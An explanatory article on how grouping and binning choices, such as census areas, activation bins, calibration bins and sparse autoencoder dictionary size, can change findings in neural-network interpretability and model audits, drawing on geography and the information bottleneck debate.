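# How the granularity of aggregation changes interpretability and audit findings for neural networks

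## Why grouping data can change a conclusion

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on examples, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers in that arithmetic, so nobody knows in advance how the finished network will work. Interpretability researchers try to work this out by examining the network's internals. Auditors mostly test whether its outputs meet some requirement, for instance that a loan classifier makes mistakes equally often for men and for women. Both collect too many measurements to read one by one, so they sort the measurements into groups and report on the groups.

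Activations are the numbers, or vectors of numbers, that a network computes internally for a given input. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes new activations at every token. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A latent is one entry in that dictionary, with its direction and its activation value. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to a researcher, carries out a particular behaviour. Behaviour is what the model outputs, and most audits measure only behaviour.

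Researchers group data at almost every step. They bin a latent's values to check whether it means the same thing when it is weak as when it is strong. The size of an SAE's dictionary determines how finely it divides the activations. Researchers also sort neurons and latents into clusters, and they combine a detector's scores on hundreds of tokens into one verdict on a text. They describe circuits as a handful of components or as thousands of connections. Auditors divide people into subgroups, test questions into task types and failures into categories.

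Each of these groupings involves three choices. The unit is what gets grouped, such as a token, a neuron or a person. The partition assigns units to groups. The summary function turns each group into one value, such as a mean, a maximum or a count. "The average activation of this latent on French text" takes the token as its unit, language as its partition and the mean as its summary. Using the maximum instead would make a latent that responds strongly to one French word in ten thousand look highly active rather than almost inactive. The aggregation level, meaning how coarse or fine the groups are, is a property of the partition, but as this example shows, changing the summary function can also change a result.

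Researchers often choose their unit of analysis out of habit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) observes that they typically start from a favoured object (the neuron, the feature, the attention head, the circuit) and then tend to assume that the phenomenon itself is organised at the level where their method gave promising results. It recommends treating that level as a hypothesis.

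### The modifiable areal unit problem

Geographers have studied this problem for about ninety years, because a census reports statistics for areas whose boundaries someone has to choose. They call it the modifiable areal unit problem, in which the same people give different statistics when grouped into different areas. The difference is called a scale effect when it comes from merging small areas into fewer, larger ones, and a zoning effect when it comes from moving the boundaries without changing the number of areas.

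Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, illustrates both scale and zoning effects with data from Washington, D.C. The city has 433 census block groups, which nest inside 188 tracts, and 27 zip codes. The non-white share of the city's population is 69.2%, but the average share is 71.8% across block groups, 72.4% across tracts and 56.1% across zip codes. Wong's averages count every area equally regardless of population, so part of the spread comes from the summary function. Weighting each area by its population would give 69.2% every time. The zip codes differ from the tracts in both number and boundaries, so comparing them mixes the effects of scale and zoning.

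Gehlke and Biehl noticed the scale effect in 1934. Juvenile delinquency and monthly rents had a correlation of −0.50 across 252 areas, which strengthened to −0.76 as they merged the areas step by step down to 25. Openshaw and Taylor, who named the effect in 1979, correlated the Republican share of the vote in Iowa with the share of residents over 65. The correlation was 0.35 across the state's 99 counties. They then grouped the counties into six regions in several ways. The correlation was 0.27 with congressional districts and 0.86 with regions based on urban and rural types. This difference is a zoning effect because the number of regions stayed the same.

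A later simulation, *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, put artificial data with the same starting correlation on the same map of counties and merged the counties at random 1,000 times. For one pair of variables, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 when the counties were merged into 45 regions, and from −0.76 to 0.90 when they were merged into 10.

A four-point example shows how grouping can change a conclusion. Items A, B, C and D have (x, y) values (0, 1), (1, 0), (2, 3) and (3, 2). The best-fitting line for all four has a slope of 0.6, and their correlation is also 0.6. We can group the items into two pairs in three ways, replacing each pair with its average.

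| Pairs | Averages | Slope between averages | Correlation inside pairs | Share of variation between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB and CD | (0.5, 0.5) and (2.5, 2.5) | +1 | −1 | 80% |
| AC and BD | (1, 2) and (2, 1) | −1 | +1 | 20% |
| AD and BC | (1.5, 1.5) twice | none | +0.6 | 0% |

The aggregation level is the same in every row, and so are the data and the summary function. An analyst who saw only the averages would report a rising relation, a falling one or no variation at all, depending on who was paired with whom. (The correlation inside pairs comes from each item's distance from its own pair's average.)

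### From groups to individuals, and back

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a relation between groups also holds between their members. The classic demonstration is sociologist Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which used literacy figures for the 97 million Americans aged ten and over in the 1930 census. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.20. The correlation between the two percentages was 0.77 across the 48 states and 0.95 across the Census Bureau's nine large divisions. For foreign birth, even the sign changed. Immigrants were somewhat more likely than natives to be illiterate, with an individual correlation of 0.12, but the correlation was −0.53 across states and −0.62 across divisions. A reversal like this arises when immigrants live disproportionately in places with low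 illiteracy, because the percentages for each place don't show which residents are illiterate.

Robinson also gave the exact relation between the levels. Write $r$ for the correlation across individuals, $r_B$ for the correlation between group averages and $r_W$ for the correlation inside groups. Let $\eta_X^2$ and $\eta_Y^2$ be the shares of each variable's variation that lie between groups. Rearranged, his equation reads

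$$r = \eta_X\eta_Y\, r_B + \sqrt{(1-\eta_X^2)(1-\eta_Y^2)}\; r_W$$

The individual correlation $r$ is thus a weighted sum of the correlations between and within groups. Grouping the four points as AB and CD gives 0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, and grouping them as AC and BD gives 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × (+1) = 0.6. Someone who knows only $r_B$ cannot recover $r$, because the within-group term is missing.

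The same equation explains why coarser areas tend to show stronger correlations. Merging areas lowers both $\eta$ values because more of the variation is now within each area. Solving for $r_B$ involves dividing by their product, so $r_B$ grows. The correlation within areas also rises as they become more mixed, which lowers $r_B$, but Robinson found this effect to be the weaker of the two. Averaging over a large area cancels individual differences and leaves the regional differences that both variables share. Mennis (2019), in *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, calls this smoothing.

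Merging areas tends to strengthen correlations, but it doesn't always. If people were assigned to areas at random, the variances and the covariance would shrink in about the same proportion, so the correlation would stay about the same but become noisier. Gehlke and Biehl had a second series whose correlation started at −0.56, weakened under merging and then strengthened to −0.62. In the simulations of *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, variables with a starting correlation of 0.4 mostly showed stronger correlations after merging, unless their values hardly clustered on the map. Variables that started at 0.8 often showed no such increase.

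The reverse of the ecological fallacy is the atomistic fallacy, which assumes that a relation among individuals also holds among the groups they form. *Individuals are not small groups, II* (Kurz, 2019) simulates an example from the methodologist Ellen Hamaker, with fifty typists each typing on fifty occasions. Across typists, speed and errors have a correlation of about −0.7, because practised typists are both faster and more accurate. For any one typist the correlation is around +0.3, because hurrying causes mistakes. It would be an ecological fallacy to tell a typist to speed up in order to make fewer errors, and an atomistic fallacy to expect the fastest typists to make the most errors.

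Both errors have counterparts in work on neural networks. Suppose a researcher averages a latent's activation by topic and finds that the model refuses more requests on topics where the average is high. Within a topic, the requests with higher activation may not be the ones it refuses. In the other direction, a researcher may test neurons one at a time, find none that tracks some property, and conclude that the layer carries no information about it. As evidence against this inference, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites Rigotti and colleagues (2013), who could still read task variables from a population of neurons in the prefrontal cortex after excluding the individually selective ones. Neither level of analysis is wrong in general, since the paper also cites Bau and colleagues (2020), who found single units in artificial networks that had a clear meaning and whose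 manipulation changed the model's behaviour.

### Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, a relation holds within every group but reverses when the groups are pooled. The four points are an example, since y falls as x rises within AB and within CD but rises with x across all four. The version with success rates matters more for audits. Suppose two models have each attempted 1,000 tasks.

| | Model A | Model B |
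|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 95 of 100 (95%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Hard tasks | 300 of 900 (33.3%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| All tasks | 395 of 1,000 (39.5%) | 840 of 1,000 (84%) |

Model A scores higher than model B on both easy and hard tasks, but its overall score is less than half of B's. This happens because the overall score weights each kind of task by its share of the total, and nine in ten of A's tasks were hard, compared with one in ten of B's. Logs of ordinary use could easily have the same pattern if people send their difficult problems to the model they trust most. On an even mix of easy and hard tasks, A would lead by 64.2% to 60%, and it would lead on any other mix as long as both models got the same one.

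That proviso limits the paradox in ordinary benchmarks, where every model answers the same questions, so a model that leads in every category also leads overall. But when each of two models leads in some categories, the mix of questions can determine which one scores higher overall. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) documents this with simulations that assembled 1,000-question test sets, 100 times over, in four ways: at random, balanced by subject, and in the proportions of two existing evaluations, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. Changing the mix shifted scores and ranks and reversed some pairwise preferences, even where the leaderboard as a whole stayed broadly the same.

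Researchers also use the term "Simpson's paradox" more loosely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The results showed no such spillover when pooled over all contexts, but splitting them by context revealed significant deterioration in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, although the effect disappears in the pooled data rather than changing sign. In both cases, the pooled result can mislead anyone relying on the audit.

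The finer breakdown is the better way to compare the two models if the tasks were labelled easy or hard independently of the models' answers. Suppose instead that "hard" meant "the model's answer ran to more than a page". A long-winded model would then have some easy questions counted as hard, so comparing the models within each group would no longer compare them on similar tasks. Choosing between the tables requires knowing how the tasks were grouped, which the figures alone don't show.

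### Lost detail and false patterns

Some groupings only remove information. Averaging AD and BC, for example, hides a real relation without creating a false one. Wong's tracts show a milder loss. The standard deviation of the non-white share is 0.344 across block groups but 0.327 across tracts, because merging smooths out some of the differences. If the merged areas had been identical, no detail would have been lost. In an audit, losing detail can mean missing a problem. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) illustrates this with a map of 52 people, 24 of whom receive a positive decision from a classifier. The auditor wants to find places where the rate differs from the overall 46%, but does not know their shape or position beforehand, and a single way of dividing the map can split them.

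Grouping can also produce a relation that the finer data contradict. *Incorporating geography into a new generalized theoretical and statistical framework* (Tuson, Yap and colleagues, 2019) simulates two variables with no significant association at the smallest unit (p = 0.486). Merging the units one way gives a slope of −0.86, and merging them another way gives +0.54, both with p below 0.001. In *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025) scattered random values for three variables over a grid of 10,000 cells and merged the cells into blocks of 4 to 100, sometimes shifting the blocks by one cell. When all values were equally likely, the estimates changed only a little. When the probabilities were uneven, one variable's association with the outcome was significantly negative across single cells but significantly positive in most of the merged versions.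 A small p-value does not rule out this problem, because it accounts for chance in the data but not for the analyst's choice of blocks.

False patterns are more likely when there are very few groups. For example, Lee and colleagues report a nearly perfect negative correlation between population density and the Democratic vote across Idaho's congressional districts, but Idaho has only two districts, and any two points lie on a straight line. The same caution applies to the slopes of +1 and −1 in the four-item example and to a comparison of two clusters of neurons.

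The trend is "false" only in a limited sense, because the averages of AC and BD really do slope downwards. The error is to treat that slope as a fact about the items, or to give weight to a partition that there is no good reason to use. Geographers disagree about the implications. Tuson and colleagues argue that researchers should draw conclusions only at the smallest meaningful unit, because estimates from coarser units are systematically biased. Wong reports the opposite view, that results should differ between scales because different processes operate at them. Mennis likewise warns against dismissing a result merely because it appears at one scale and not at another.

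A coarser description of neural networks can reveal something real that a finer one obscures. Researchers had disagreed about whether networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) all learn the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion to comparisons at different levels of abstraction. The networks' circuits differ, but a more abstract description shows that they share one algorithm. The evidence is not always this clear. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that some defensible analyses of one model on one task attribute its behaviour to early layers, while others attribute it to late layers.

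### Where the analogy with maps stops

City blocks have fixed locations, so everyone agrees on which ones are neighbours before any analysis begins. Officials may still draw districts badly, but they normally merge only neighbouring blocks. Since nearby places tend to resemble each other, this limits how much merging distorts the results. When *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics* merged 400 artificial regions into 40, the covariance between two variables shrank by about 58% if similar values lay close together, and by about 96% if neighbours tended to differ.

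Researchers have no agreed way to decide which activation vectors are neighbours, as geographers do for places on a map. Consider the vectors (1, 0), (10, 0) and (1, 1). By ordinary distance, (1, 0) is closest to (1, 1). By the angle between vectors, which many researchers prefer, it is closest to (10, 0), because the two point in the same direction. Both measures are reasonable, but they produce different neighbours and therefore different clusters. Rescaling the coordinates or reading a different layer can change the neighbours again. Researchers also have no agreed basic unit like the census block. The finest record available is the value of one neuron at one token, but interpretability researchers are still trying to find out whether that is a meaningful unit. Analysts therefore have more freedom than geographers in how they group data, and their choice can probably affect the result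 more.

Privacy rules often keep the individual records behind a census table out of reach, and much of the geographical literature deals with estimating them. Lee and colleagues distinguish this lack of data from the modifiable areal unit problem, which they consider a matter of theory. Researchers with full access to a network avoid the first problem because they can record every activation rather than infer individual values from averages, but they must still decide what to group and how. An outside auditor who receives only summary tables has both problems.

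Grouping data in a neural network is most like grouping areas on a map when the data are single activation values. Their order is the same under any distance measure, so the analyst only has to choose how many groups to make and where to put the boundaries.

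## Cutting activation values and confidence scores into bins

Researchers argued for years about whether neural networks discard information about their inputs during training, because the results depended on the number of bins and the position of their edges. The same choices affect calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Auditors use this measure to judge whether people can rely on the model's confidence.

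### What binned mutual information measures

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. For a quantity $T$ that takes the value $t$ with probability $p(t)$, it is

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

A choice among 4,096 equally likely inputs has an entropy of 12 bits, because $2^{12} = 4{,}096$. The mutual information between an input $X$ and a layer's activations $T$ is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces, on average, the uncertainty about the other:

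$$I(X;T) = H(T) - H(T\mid X)$$

The last term is the uncertainty about $T$ that remains for someone who knows $X$.

Most trained networks are deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same activations. This makes the true mutual information between inputs and activations almost useless for studying them. Many of the networks in the dispute used tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Since tanh is strictly increasing, different inputs almost always produce different activations, so the exact activations identify the input. The mutual information is therefore 12 bits throughout training when there are 4,096 inputs, and infinite when the inputs are continuous.

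To get a number that can change, researchers bin the activations. They cut each neuron's range into intervals and replace its value with the number of the interval. Write $B(T)$ for the resulting list of interval numbers across a layer. The input fixes this list as well, which leaves no uncertainty about it for someone who knows $X$:

$$I(X;B(T)) = H(B(T)) - H(B(T)\mid X) = H(B(T))$$

The estimate is therefore the entropy of a histogram, and it falls only when the activations occupy fewer bins or fill them less evenly. Researchers call this fall "compression", but the network may still respond differently to every input.

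*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) illustrates the effect with 512 inputs whose activations form four equal clusters. The information estimate is 2 bits if each cluster falls into its own bin, close to 0 if the bins are so wide that nearly all the activations share one, and about 9 bits if they are so narrow that nearly every activation has its own. Shrinking the activations has the same effect as widening the bins, so a network can appear to lose information merely because its activations get smaller.

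Layer width also matters because the bins form a grid with one dimension per neuron. With 30 bins per neuron, a layer of two neurons has 900 cells, so its binned activations can carry at most about 9.8 bits. A layer of ten neurons has about 590 trillion cells, so 4,096 inputs will rarely share a cell unless their activations are very similar.

### The dispute over compression

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained small tanh networks to sort 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits into two classes. They cut each neuron's output into 30 equal intervals between −1 and 1 and tracked the estimate in every layer. The estimate rose while the networks learned to fit the labels, then fell slowly for most of the training. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that this fall, or compression, was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting,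 in which a network does well on its training examples but badly on new ones.

Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment and got the same result with tanh. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a more widely used function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU has no upper limit, so they used 100 equal bins up to the largest activation reached during training. With ReLU, the estimate rose throughout training, with no compression phase.

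They explained the difference with a model of a single neuron with random inputs. While a tanh neuron's weight is small, its outputs lie close to zero, in a few middle bins. As the weight grows, the outputs spread over more bins and the estimate rises. Eventually the neuron saturates, meaning that nearly every output is close to −1 or 1. The two end bins then hold almost all the outputs, and the estimate falls to about 1 bit. With ReLU, half the inputs give zero, but the outputs for the other half keep spreading as the weight grows, so the estimate keeps rising.

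Saxe and colleagues weakened their comparison between tanh and ReLU by changing the bins along with the activation function. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, recount the exchange that followed on the public review site OpenReview. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and presented a ReLU network that went through both phases. Saxe and colleagues responded with two estimators that use no bins. One treats the activations as if they contained a little random noise, and the other uses the distances between nearest neighbours. Neither estimator showed the two phases in ReLU networks.

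Saxe and colleagues also changed the bins for the original tanh network. They spaced the edges evenly along each neuron's input instead of its output, which packs most of them close to −1 and 1. The compression disappeared in most layers. This is close to a pure zoning effect, because the change was in the position of the edges. But the new edges are no more natural than the old ones. With thirty of them, a single bin would cover everything from −0.94 to 0.94. When Saxe and colleagues used the computer's full numerical precision instead, the information stayed at 12 bits in most layers, as the theory predicts. It fell only in the last and smallest layers, near the end of training.

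*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) attributes the falling estimate that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby observed to clustering, seen at a resolution that depended on their bins. The true mutual information of a deterministic tanh network never changes, so the fall could not reflect a change in it, and the estimated curves flattened towards the 12-bit ceiling as the bins narrowed. Goldfeld and colleagues then built networks with random noise in every layer, which really can lose information. In these networks, the information fell when inputs of the same class drew together into tight clusters, and the entropy of the histogram followed a similar course. Schwartz-Ziv's later dissertation, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), reports that bin size strongly influences the estimate.

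Clustering did not explain good performance either. When Goldfeld and colleagues trained the noisy tanh network with a constraint that kept most neurons from saturating, the compression almost vanished. Yet accuracy on new examples was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint.

Their results also depended on whether they examined layers or single neurons. In a larger network that recognised handwritten digits, whole layers showed no compression even with only two bins per neuron, because each layer had enough neurons to give nearly every one of 10,000 images its own combination of bins. But when they measured neurons individually, the entropy of most neurons in the third layer fell gradually during training.

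Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, objected to the bins that Saxe and colleagues had used for ReLU activations. The largest activation can differ a hundredfold between layers and between stages of training, so when all the bins span a single range, every activation in some layers falls into the lowest bin. Chelombiev and colleagues instead set new bin edges for each layer at each stage, so that every bin held the same number of distinct activation values. With these adaptive bins, they found clear compression in a ReLU network, which fixed bins had understated.

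But ReLU networks that differed only in their random starting weights behaved differently. Some compressed first and then fitted the data, some only fitted and some did neither. The average over 50 networks was almost flat because the rises and falls mostly cancelled out, which hid the compression in individual networks.

By 2020 the literature was divided. Of the 20 entries in Geiger's survey table, six reported compression, five reported none and nine had mixed results.

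### Networks that need no bins

Lorenzen and colleagues first tested how the number of bins affected their results. In tanh networks, both phases remained visible with 30, 100 and 256 bins, although the estimates rose with the number of bins. In ReLU networks, 100 bins reproduced the result of Saxe and colleagues, but with 30 bins, some later layers appeared to contain more information about the correct label than earlier ones. This is impossible under the data processing inequality, because each layer computes its activations from the layer before it and cannot add information about the label.

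Binning can cause this because the network computes with the exact activations, not the bins. Suppose two inputs produce activations of 0.01 and 0.02, which share a bin, and the next layer multiplies them by 50. The results, 0.5 and 1.0, fall into different bins, so the second layer seems to contain information that the first one lacked.

Lorenzen and colleagues then limited each neuron to 256 values (8 bits) during training, so any loss of information happened in the network itself. They trained tanh and ReLU networks 50 times each on the original task. The output layer compressed in both kinds of network. Only the last hidden layer compressed in the tanh networks, and no hidden layer did in the ReLU networks. Binning was therefore not the sole cause of the 2017 result, but Saxe and colleagues were right that the result did not hold for every network.

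The choice of resolution still had some effect. With 32 bits per neuron the networks lost almost no information, and with 4 bits they lost more, much as they appeared to under coarse binning. The 4-bit networks also fitted the data less well, which suggests that coarse bins discard detail that a network needs. In a separate experiment with handwritten digits, a ReLU network that narrowed to two neurons compressed slightly, but its accuracy was only about 90%. Wider networks exceeded 95%, but their information stayed at its maximum, leaving almost nothing to analyse.

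Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, studied 375 networks in which the neurons of interest output only 0 or 1. They also calculate that a reliable estimate for a layer of eight neurons with 256 values each, which has about $10^{19}$ possible states, would take about $10^{35}$ examples. With too few examples, nearly every one produces a different state and the estimate stays at its maximum, just as it does when bins are too narrow. Their criticism of Lorenzen and colleagues applies more to the experiment with handwritten digits than to the main one, which used all 4,096 possible inputs.

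Results from binary networks also cast doubt on the early rise in the estimate. The estimate for binary networks started at the maximum, whereas binned estimates for ordinary networks start low. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that the binned estimates start low because small starting weights put all the activations into a few bins.

In most of their experiments, the estimate ended at least 25% below its peak, although this measure counts a fall at any stage, even one that partly reverses later. Compression was an unreliable sign of good performance. Of 19 correlations between the information in a layer and the network's accuracy, across different datasets and designs, 12 were significantly positive and four were significantly negative. One likely reason is that the estimate falls whether a layer loses irrelevant detail or information that the task requires.

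The original claim thus has little support left as an explanation of why networks do well on new examples. There is better evidence that activations for inputs of the same class often cluster during training, to a degree that depends on the network and the resolution of the measurement. Theorists have since accepted much of the criticism. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) concludes that the compression in tanh networks was not a genuine information-theoretic effect, and *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the inconsistent findings to estimators that are highly sensitive to their settings.

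### Why wide bins hide calibration error

A model is well calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level of confidence. To check this, analysts sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare the averages. The usual measure is expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

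Here $n$ is the total number of answers, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ is the share of answers in that bin that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ is their average confidence.

Merging bins can never raise this error. Let $a_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, let $c_i$ be its confidence, and let $g_b$ be the sum of $a_i - c_i$ over bin $b$. The formula then simplifies to

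$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_b |g_b|$$

Merging bins 1 and 2 replaces $|g_1| + |g_2|$ with $|g_1 + g_2|$, which is never larger. The error stays the same if the model is overconfident in both bins or underconfident in both, but it falls if the model is overconfident in one and underconfident in the other, because $g_1$ and $g_2$ then partly or wholly cancel.

Suppose half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.72 and an accuracy of 0.82, while the other half have a confidence of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.68. With ten equal bins between 0 and 1, all the answers fall in the bin from 0.7 to 0.8, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the measured calibration error is 0. Using twenty equal bins splits that bin at 0.75, which leaves a gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy on each side and raises the measured error to 0.10.

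The proof applies only when the wider bins are unions of the narrower ones. Splitting each of ten equal bins in half gives twenty, so using twenty bins cannot lower the error on the same answers. Ten equal bins cannot be formed by merging fifteen, so going from 10 to 15 can raise or lower the error.

### Why narrow bins create it

Take a perfectly calibrated model, and suppose that each of $K$ bins contains $n/K$ answers with the same probability $p$ of being correct. By chance, the share of correct answers in a bin will still differ from $p$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)K/n}$. If these deviations follow a normal distribution, their average size, ignoring the sign, is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times the standard deviation. The expected error is therefore about

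$$\sqrt{\frac{2Kp(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

although the true error is zero. With $p = 0.75$ and 1,000 answers, it comes to about 0.04 for 15 bins and 0.11 for 100. The absolute value in the formula for calibration error stops chance deviations in opposite directions from cancelling between bins. Getting the spurious error down to 0.01 with 15 bins would take about 18,000 answers. Analysts can estimate its size for their own data by simulating right and wrong answers, using the stated confidences as the probabilities, and then recomputing the error with the same bins. (Similar noise exaggerates differences between small subgroups of people.)

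Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, works out how many bins are too many in a related problem, testing forecasts of a continuous quantity such as temperature. For each forecast, the analyst records the percentile at which the outcome fell. If the forecasts are well calibrated, these percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1. In Kipnis's example of 5,000 forecasts, the density of the percentiles rises above and falls below the even level 50 times. With exactly 50 bins, every excess would cancel a shortage in the same bin, so the binned error would be zero.

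But with too many bins, noise would hide the pattern. Kipnis puts the limit at 303 bins if the chances of a false alarm and of a missed error are to total at most 10%. The limit depends on the size of the error the analyst wants to detect, and halving that size cuts the limit to a sixteenth. The formula does not apply directly to answers that are simply right or wrong, but the same trade-off does.

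### How much the bins matter in practice

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked language models to answer questions and state their confidence as a whole number, normally from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its responses, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave 95 in 42% of cases. Because so many answers share a few values, the exact position of a bin edge can matter a great deal. With ten equal bins, for example, 95 and 100 share a bin, and 90 joins them only if each bin includes its lower edge rather than its upper one.

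The table gives the calibration error of GPT-5.2 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Equal-width bins each cover a range of confidence scores of the same length, while equal-mass bins each contain about the same number of answers.

| Model and confidence scale | 10 equal-width bins | 15 equal-width bins | 20 equal-width bins | 10 equal-mass bins |
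|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2, 0–20 | 0.051 | 0.054 | 0.058 | 0.048 |
| Maverick, 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.132 | 0.145 | 0.078 |
| Maverick, 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.089 | 0.075 |

Dai and Wang say the shift between 10 and 20 bins for GPT-5.2 is up to about 13%, but the figures in their table differ by 24%. Chance alone does not explain calibration errors of this size. A perfectly calibrated model with GPT-5.2's accuracy of 85% would have a measured error of about 0.04 with 20 equally full bins, and less when most bins are nearly empty, as they are here.

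For both models, the 0–20 confidence scale had the lowest error, the 0–50 scale fell in between, and the 0–100 scale had the highest, whether the scores were cut into 10, 15 or 20 equal-width bins. GPT-5.2 also had a lower error than Maverick whenever both used the same scale. Comparisons between the models on different scales were less stable. GPT-5.2 on the 0–100 scale tied with Maverick on the 0–20 scale with 10 equal-width bins, but its error was higher with 15 or 20 equal-width bins and clearly lower with equal-mass bins.

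Switching to equal-mass bins while keeping their number at ten is a zoning effect. For both models on the 0–100 scale, it changed the error by more than doubling the number of bins did. It also nearly removes the advantage of the shorter scale. With ten equal-width bins, moving GPT-5.2 from 0–100 to 0–20 lowers the error by about 0.03. With equal-mass bins it lowers it by 0.003, which is probably too little to distinguish from chance with 1,000 questions. The ranking survives, but an auditor could reasonably conclude from one column that the scale matters and from another that it hardly does. (Dai and Wang's main evidence for the shorter scale is a different measure, meta-d′.)

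Equal-mass bins avoid empty bins, but they work poorly when many answers have the same confidence. If four in ten answers have a confidence of 95, ten equal bins must split those answers, and the result can depend on how the analyst breaks the ties. If a model uses only a couple of dozen values, the analyst can instead give each value its own bin, which leaves no edges to choose. By the proof above, this also gives the highest error of any grouping that keeps identical values together, though rarely used values add noise.

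### Measures without bins

Kernel smoothing estimates the accuracy at each confidence level from nearby answers, giving the closest ones the most weight. It needs no bin edges, but the analyst must still choose how quickly the weights fall with distance, and a wide kernel averages errors together much as a wide bin does. Geiger makes the same point about kernel estimates of mutual information. The noise-based estimator that Saxe and colleagues used in reply to their critics therefore still required choosing a resolution.

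Isotonic regression assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, and it groups the data accordingly. This reduces noise when the assumption holds. In the example with confidences of 0.72 and 0.78, however, accuracy really falls, from 0.82 to 0.68. The method would treat the fall as noise and assign both groups an accuracy of 0.75, so the measured error would be 0.03 instead of 0.10.

Another approach, which requires no bin width, is to sort the answers by confidence, keep a running total of the differences between correctness and confidence, and report the largest total as a share of all answers. In the same example, the total reaches 0.05 halfway through and then returns to zero. This measure is good at detecting errors that go in one direction over a long stretch of the scale, but it can miss errors that alternate in direction.

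The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, requires no binning, but it mixes calibration with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A perfectly calibrated model that always gives a confidence of 0.75 scores 0.19, while one that is always certain and always right scores 0.

AUROC measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Here it is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one. Halving every confidence would make a well-calibrated model underconfident but leave its AUROC unchanged. Dai and Wang recommend reporting meta-d′, a measure from psychology that also concerns this separation, alongside calibration error. To calculate it, they count confidences above 0.9 (0.95 in a second version) as high and all others as low, which again sorts the answers into two bins.

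## How the size of a sparse autoencoder decides which features are found

The dictionary size of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) affects how finely it divides whole activation vectors into features, much as the number of bins sets how finely a single activation value is divided. More bins give a finer view of the same quantity. A larger dictionary is also finer, but it can contain different features from a smaller one, and some of the smaller dictionary's features may be missing or fail to activate on some inputs where they should.

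### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into $m$ latent values, where $m$ is the dictionary size:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + c)$$

Training sets the matrix $W$ and the vector $c$. After ReLU, most latents are at zero on any one token. The list $z$ is the sparse code. The decoder then multiplies each latent's value $z_i$ by that latent's direction $d_i$ and adds everything to a constant vector $b$:

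$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Training looks for the encoder and decoder that make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over millions of tokens:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each unit of latent activation. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction $d_i$ at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the directions. Top-k SAEs, a common variant, have no penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latent values on each token.

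The dictionary size of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) limits how many different things can have their own direction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on activations from the eighth layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The table covers five of them.

| Dictionary size | Latents active per token | Reconstruction error |
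|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

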